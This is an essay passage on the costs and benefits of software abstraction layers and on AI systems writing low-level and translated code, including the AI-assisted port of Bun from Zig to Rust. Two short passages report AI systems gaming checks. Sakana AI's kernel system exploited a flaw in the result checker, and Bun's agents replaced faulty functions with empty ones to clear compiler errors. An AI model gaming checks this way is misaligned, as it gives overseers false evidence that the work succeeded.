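Butler Lampson warned in *Hints for Computer System Design* (1983) that small overheads build up quickly. If each of six layers uses 50 per cent more resources than is reasonable, the whole system uses 1.5⁶, or about 11, times as much as is reasonable. Overheads in software multiply from layer to layer, whereas losses of value add up in the bound that Abel and colleagues proved for stacked abstractions.

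Charles Leiserson and colleagues measured a more extreme case in *Science* in 2020. They started with a simple Python program that multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core computer, then tuned it step by step.

| Version | Time (seconds) | Speed compared with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | 1 |
| Java | 2,373 | 11 |
| C | 543 | 47 |
| C, using all the cores | 70 | 366 |
| Reordered to reuse data in fast memory | 3.8 | 6,727 |
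| Vector instructions added by the compiler | 1.1 | 23,224 |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.41 | 62,806 |

Rewriting the program in C instead of Python made it 47 times faster. The remaining factor of about 1,300 came from fitting the program to parts of the machine that ordinary C code also hides, such as separate cores, small fast memories, and vector instructions, which process several numbers at once.

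The IBM 704 could do up to about 12,000 floating-point additions per second. The fastest version in the table does about 28 million times as many operations per second, and the Python version only about 450 times as many. A programmer who writes simple Python therefore gives up most of the speed gained from 60 years of better hardware, but can get nearly all of it back by calling a matrix multiplication routine from a library, which somebody else has already tuned.

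Some drawbacks of abstraction appear only in certain circumstances. Joel Spolsky's essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) argues that every non-trivial abstraction leaks to some degree, so programmers sometimes have to deal with what it was supposed to hide. One of his examples is a program that goes through a large table of numbers. The programmer can treat memory as one long row of cells that are equally quick to reach, but the operating system keeps some blocks of memory, called pages, on disk, and fetching a page takes far longer than reading a number already in main memory.

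Suppose the table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, each page holds 512 numbers, and the computer stores the table row by row. A program that adds up the numbers along each row uses all 512 numbers on a page before it needs the next, so it fetches each of the table's 32,768 pages once. A program that adds down the columns needs a different page for each successive number. If main memory holds only 1,000 pages, the computer has removed each page from memory by the time the program needs it again, so the program fetches a page almost 17 million times. Both programs compute the same total, but the second makes 512 times as many fetches.

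Lampson helps explain why so many leaks affect speed. A layer's documentation usually defines the service it provides but seldom specifies how long it should reasonably take, so programmers can rely on the answer but not on when it will arrive.

Spolsky concludes that abstractions save programmers time working but not time learning, because programmers must understand the layer below to fix a leak. *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes the reply that his law is too sweeping, because software for very large whole numbers, for example, gives the same results however the processor multiplies. According to the same reply, large programs would be too entangled to maintain without abstractions.

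### Why cheaper machines brought more layers

In 1954, according to Backus, the programmers at a computing centre usually cost at least as much as the computer. Debugging took a quarter to a half of the computer's time, so programming and debugging together accounted for as much as three quarters of the total cost. He expected that share to grow as computers became cheaper, and this cost was one of his main reasons for proposing Fortran.

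Suppose a program costs $50 in programmers' thinking time and $50 in machine time. A new layer would cut the thinking time to a quarter but double the machine time. The total would rise from $100 to $112.50, so the layer isn't worth using. If the price of machine time then falls to a tenth, the layer becomes worthwhile, because the program costs $22.50 with it and $55 without it.

Layers also let people write programs they would otherwise not have attempted. Backus mentions a program for proving theorems in geometry that would need about 16,000 machine instructions. Some of the people writing such programs felt the task would be virtually impossible if they also had to deal with the details of the machine. Another reason for layers, besides cost, is that Fortran let people run the same program on different computers. All these reasons involve saving people work, and none depends on computation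 being scarce.

### How far the comparison holds

The history of software is weaker evidence than it looks that abundant computation leads to more abstraction, because a layer of software differs from a concept such as "marsh".

A correct layer of software usually slows a program without making it less accurate. Its designers specify what it must do, and every implementation that meets the specification gives the same results. In the terms used for agents, the layer is a lossless abstraction for any task that depends only on those results. Dijkstra thought the purpose of abstraction was to create a new level at which people can be absolutely precise. Amir Yazdanbakhsh quotes this remark in an article for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects. The hiker, by contrast, has no specification of exactly where a marsh begins, and two spots in the same marsh may differ in ways that matter.

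Engineers also build computers to fit the abstraction, which nobody did with the forest on the hiker's map. The voltage in a wire can take any value within a range, but engineers design circuits to push it towards one of two levels, so that programmers can treat it as a 0 or a 1.

Some layers of software lose accuracy. Most programs store numbers with fractional parts to about 16 significant digits, so adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives a result slightly different from 0.3. Spolsky describes an email system that treated files on another computer as if they were local and lost a few messages while that computer was down.

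Programming therefore provides evidence about only some meanings of "removing abstraction". Programmers with more computation keep their hierarchies and high-level concepts, but this is little evidence about whether an agent with more computation would keep lossy summaries of the world.

Instructions in English are closer to the hiker's "marsh" than to older layers such as Fortran. A compiler translates a program by fixed rules, but a language model may write two different programs from the same request, and both may differ from what the user meant. Yazdanbakhsh points out that AI systems built from several models produce uncertain outputs at every level, so a small error in one part can spread through the rest. Dijkstra argued in the 1970s that programming in natural language was a foolish aim, because the narrowness of formal languages rules out many kinds of nonsense.

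### Compilers that merge layers

The processor runs a single stream of instructions, just as a layered agent produces a single stream of ground actions. A compiler can therefore merge the parts of a program, as Parnas suggested, and then delete unnecessary work.

Fortran's compiler already rearranged programs heavily. Backus recalls that the same DO statement might produce no instructions in one place and many scattered ones in another. The changes surprised even members of his team, who would not have thought of them.

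Merging layers can matter even more for neural networks. Suppose a program doubles a billion numbers, adds 1 to each, and replaces negative results with zero. If each step is a separate operation that reads all the numbers from memory and writes them back, the program moves six billion numbers. A compiler can combine the steps so that the program reads and writes each number only once, moving two billion. PyTorch's developers reported in 2024 that the compiler for their widely used neural network framework made models run about 2.3 times as fast on average, and train about 1.4 times as fast.

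More computation at compile time can therefore reduce the run-time overhead of layers. The programmer still sees three separate steps and can change one without thinking about how the compiler combines them.

### When thought becomes cheap too

In the example of the slow layer, programming took 50 units of thought, and machine time had fallen from 50 units to 5. If AI also cuts the units spent on thought by a factor of ten, the program takes 10 units in total without the layer and 11.25 with it, so dropping the layer is better again. The choice depends on how the units spent on thought compare with the units spent on running the program. For a program that runs trillions of times, saving a single instruction can be worth a lot of thought.

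AI systems have made some of their clearest low-level gains in programs of this kind. In 2023 Google DeepMind published AlphaDev, a system that searched for short sorting programs in assembly language. For sorting three items, it found a program with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. DeepMind reported that its routines made sorting up to 70 per cent faster for very short lists and about 1.7 per cent faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The researchers then translated the routines back into C++, a high-level language, to add them to a standard library that people maintain in that language.

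AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and automated tests to select the best. It worked at several levels. It made an important routine for training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. It sped up another routine by as much as 32.5 per cent by editing compiler-optimised code, which engineers seldom edit directly. At a lower level, it found unnecessary bits in a circuit design.

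Language models have also become better at writing kernels, the small routines that perform most of the computation on graphics processors. When researchers at Stanford introduced a test called KernelBench in early 2025, the best models matched PyTorch's standard speed on fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks. In February 2026 researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that kernels written by their CUDA Agent ran faster than code from PyTorch's compiler on every task in KernelBench's two easier levels and 92 per cent of tasks in the hardest. These kernels are written in CUDA, an extension of C++, so a compiler still chooses the machine instructions.

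Speed tests at this level can mislead. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI said its new system made kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users soon found that some of the gains were false, and the company acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the code that checked the results.

Models have had mixed results with assembly language. Anjiang Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to speed up programs that a standard compiler had already optimised at its highest common setting. The new versions ran 1.47 times as fast on average and passed 96 per cent of the tests. A compiler that failed 4 per cent of its tests would be unusable, but a programmer could keep the original wherever the new version fails. In another 2025 study, language models had low success rates when asked to translate C into assembly without a compiler. Neither study had a model write the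 same programs from scratch in both assembly and a high-level language, so neither directly measures how much a high-level language helps.

In February 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops language models, said that people might stop coding by the end of the year because AI would write machine code directly. He also expected that code to be more efficient than a compiler's. The results with kernels and assembly support his claim about efficiency for short, heavily used routines, but they are much weaker evidence about whole programs.

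A high-level language saves work for an AI as it does for a person, because an AI's thinking also takes computation. At Fortran's ratio of seven machine instructions per statement, a program of 1,000 statements becomes 7,000 instructions. If the AI gets one line in 1,000 wrong in either language, its chance of writing the whole program without an error is about 37 per cent in the high-level language and 0.1 per cent in machine code. Longer code also takes up more of the limited text that a coding agent can read at once.

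A much more reliable AI would reduce this disadvantage. But even if it never made mistakes, writing seven times as many lines would take it more work, while a compiler does the same translation with very little computation. Such an AI would have good reason to write most of a program in a high-level language and work on the machine code only where speed matters. Programmers have long mixed levels like this. An extension of Fortran that Backus described in 1958 let them insert machine instructions among ordinary statements.

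### The port of Bun

AI made it much cheaper to rewrite Bun, a large and widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner created Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. In May 2026 he used AI agents to translate all of it into Rust, whose compiler checks much of the memory management. His account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), is not independent, because Bun belongs to Anthropic, which makes the models he used.

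The original had 535,496 lines of Zig. About 64 agents worked at a time, and the translation took 11 days. At Anthropic's prices for outside customers it would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per original line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program would have needed about a year.

Even with this much computation available, the team chose a language that does more of the programmer's work rather than a lower-level one. Many of Bun's crashes happened because it used a piece of memory after releasing it, or released it twice. Rust's compiler rejects such code in the part of the language called safe Rust. Rust also releases memory automatically when a program has finished with it, whereas Zig programmers have to write the clean-up in each place that needs it. In one test, the old version of Bun used 6,745 megabytes after 2,000 builds of a small project, and the new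 version used 609.

The compiler's checks also helped the agents. At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed. They would have had no such list if they had been writing machine code. But the agents first tried to remove errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, so Sumner had to change their instructions. Other agents reviewed every change for mistakes.

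The team could also run the existing tests, which contain more than a million individual checks, on the new version. The tests are in TypeScript, which runs on top of Bun, so they depend only on what Bun does and not on the language Bun is written in. Parnas wanted this benefit for modules, and here it extends to a whole program.

The port introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but mean different things. For example, one check in Bun's Zig code also added a file to a list. That kind of check runs in every version of the program, but the agents translated it into a Rust form that the compiler leaves out of the released version. As a result, the released version stopped adding the file, although the developer version still worked.

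Sumner reports that the Rust version is 2 to 5 per cent faster and attributes this to a compiler feature that merges code across the boundary between Rust and C++. Willison (2026), a programmer, checked his copy of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and found signs that it contained the new version of Bun before that version's general release.

It is less clear how much Zig contributed to Bun's earlier bugs. Sumner notes that other Zig projects don't have the same bugs, and that Bun unusually combines manual memory management with JavaScript's garbage collection. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, recalls that Sumner moved fast when he joined the Zig community and took on problems he was not yet equipped to solve.

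People's needs also partly explain the choice of Rust. Sumner wanted his team to be able to maintain the new code, so the agents kept it as close as possible to the old code. A team that never read its own code might have chosen differently, but it would still have needed a way to find the memory errors.

### Proof across the layers

A programmer who relies on a layer has to trust whoever built it. Compilers deserve less trust than most programmers give them. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers with randomly generated programs and reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code from a valid program. In CompCert, a compiler whose main stages have been mathematically proved correct, they found errors only in the parts the proof did not cover.

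End-to-end verification extends such proofs to a whole stack of layers. In 2021 Andres Erbsen and colleagues at MIT published a proof for a small controller that switches a light on and off in response to network messages. They proved that the program meets its specification, that the compiler preserves the program's behaviour, and that the processor correctly executes the resulting machine code. They combined these results into one theorem, which mentions the messages, the light and the circuit description but not the programming language or the machine code. They could not have combined them if the proofs for two layers had relied on conflicting assumptions about the instructions that pass between those layers.

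The inner layers remain, but users now have to trust only the statement at the top, the description of the hardware at the bottom, and the program that checks the proof. The layers made the proof manageable because the researchers could prove each one separately, as Dijkstra had hoped. A direct proof would have had to connect the network messages to the circuit in one step.

Such proofs have taken a lot of thought. The team that verified seL4, a small operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C, spent roughly 20 person-years on the project. If AI makes proofs much easier to produce, it could write machine code directly and prove that the code meets its specification, and nobody would need to read a high-level version. To find a proof for a large program, the AI would probably still prove facts about parts of the code and reuse them. People would still have to read the specification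 to check that it describes what they want, which the proof can't establish.
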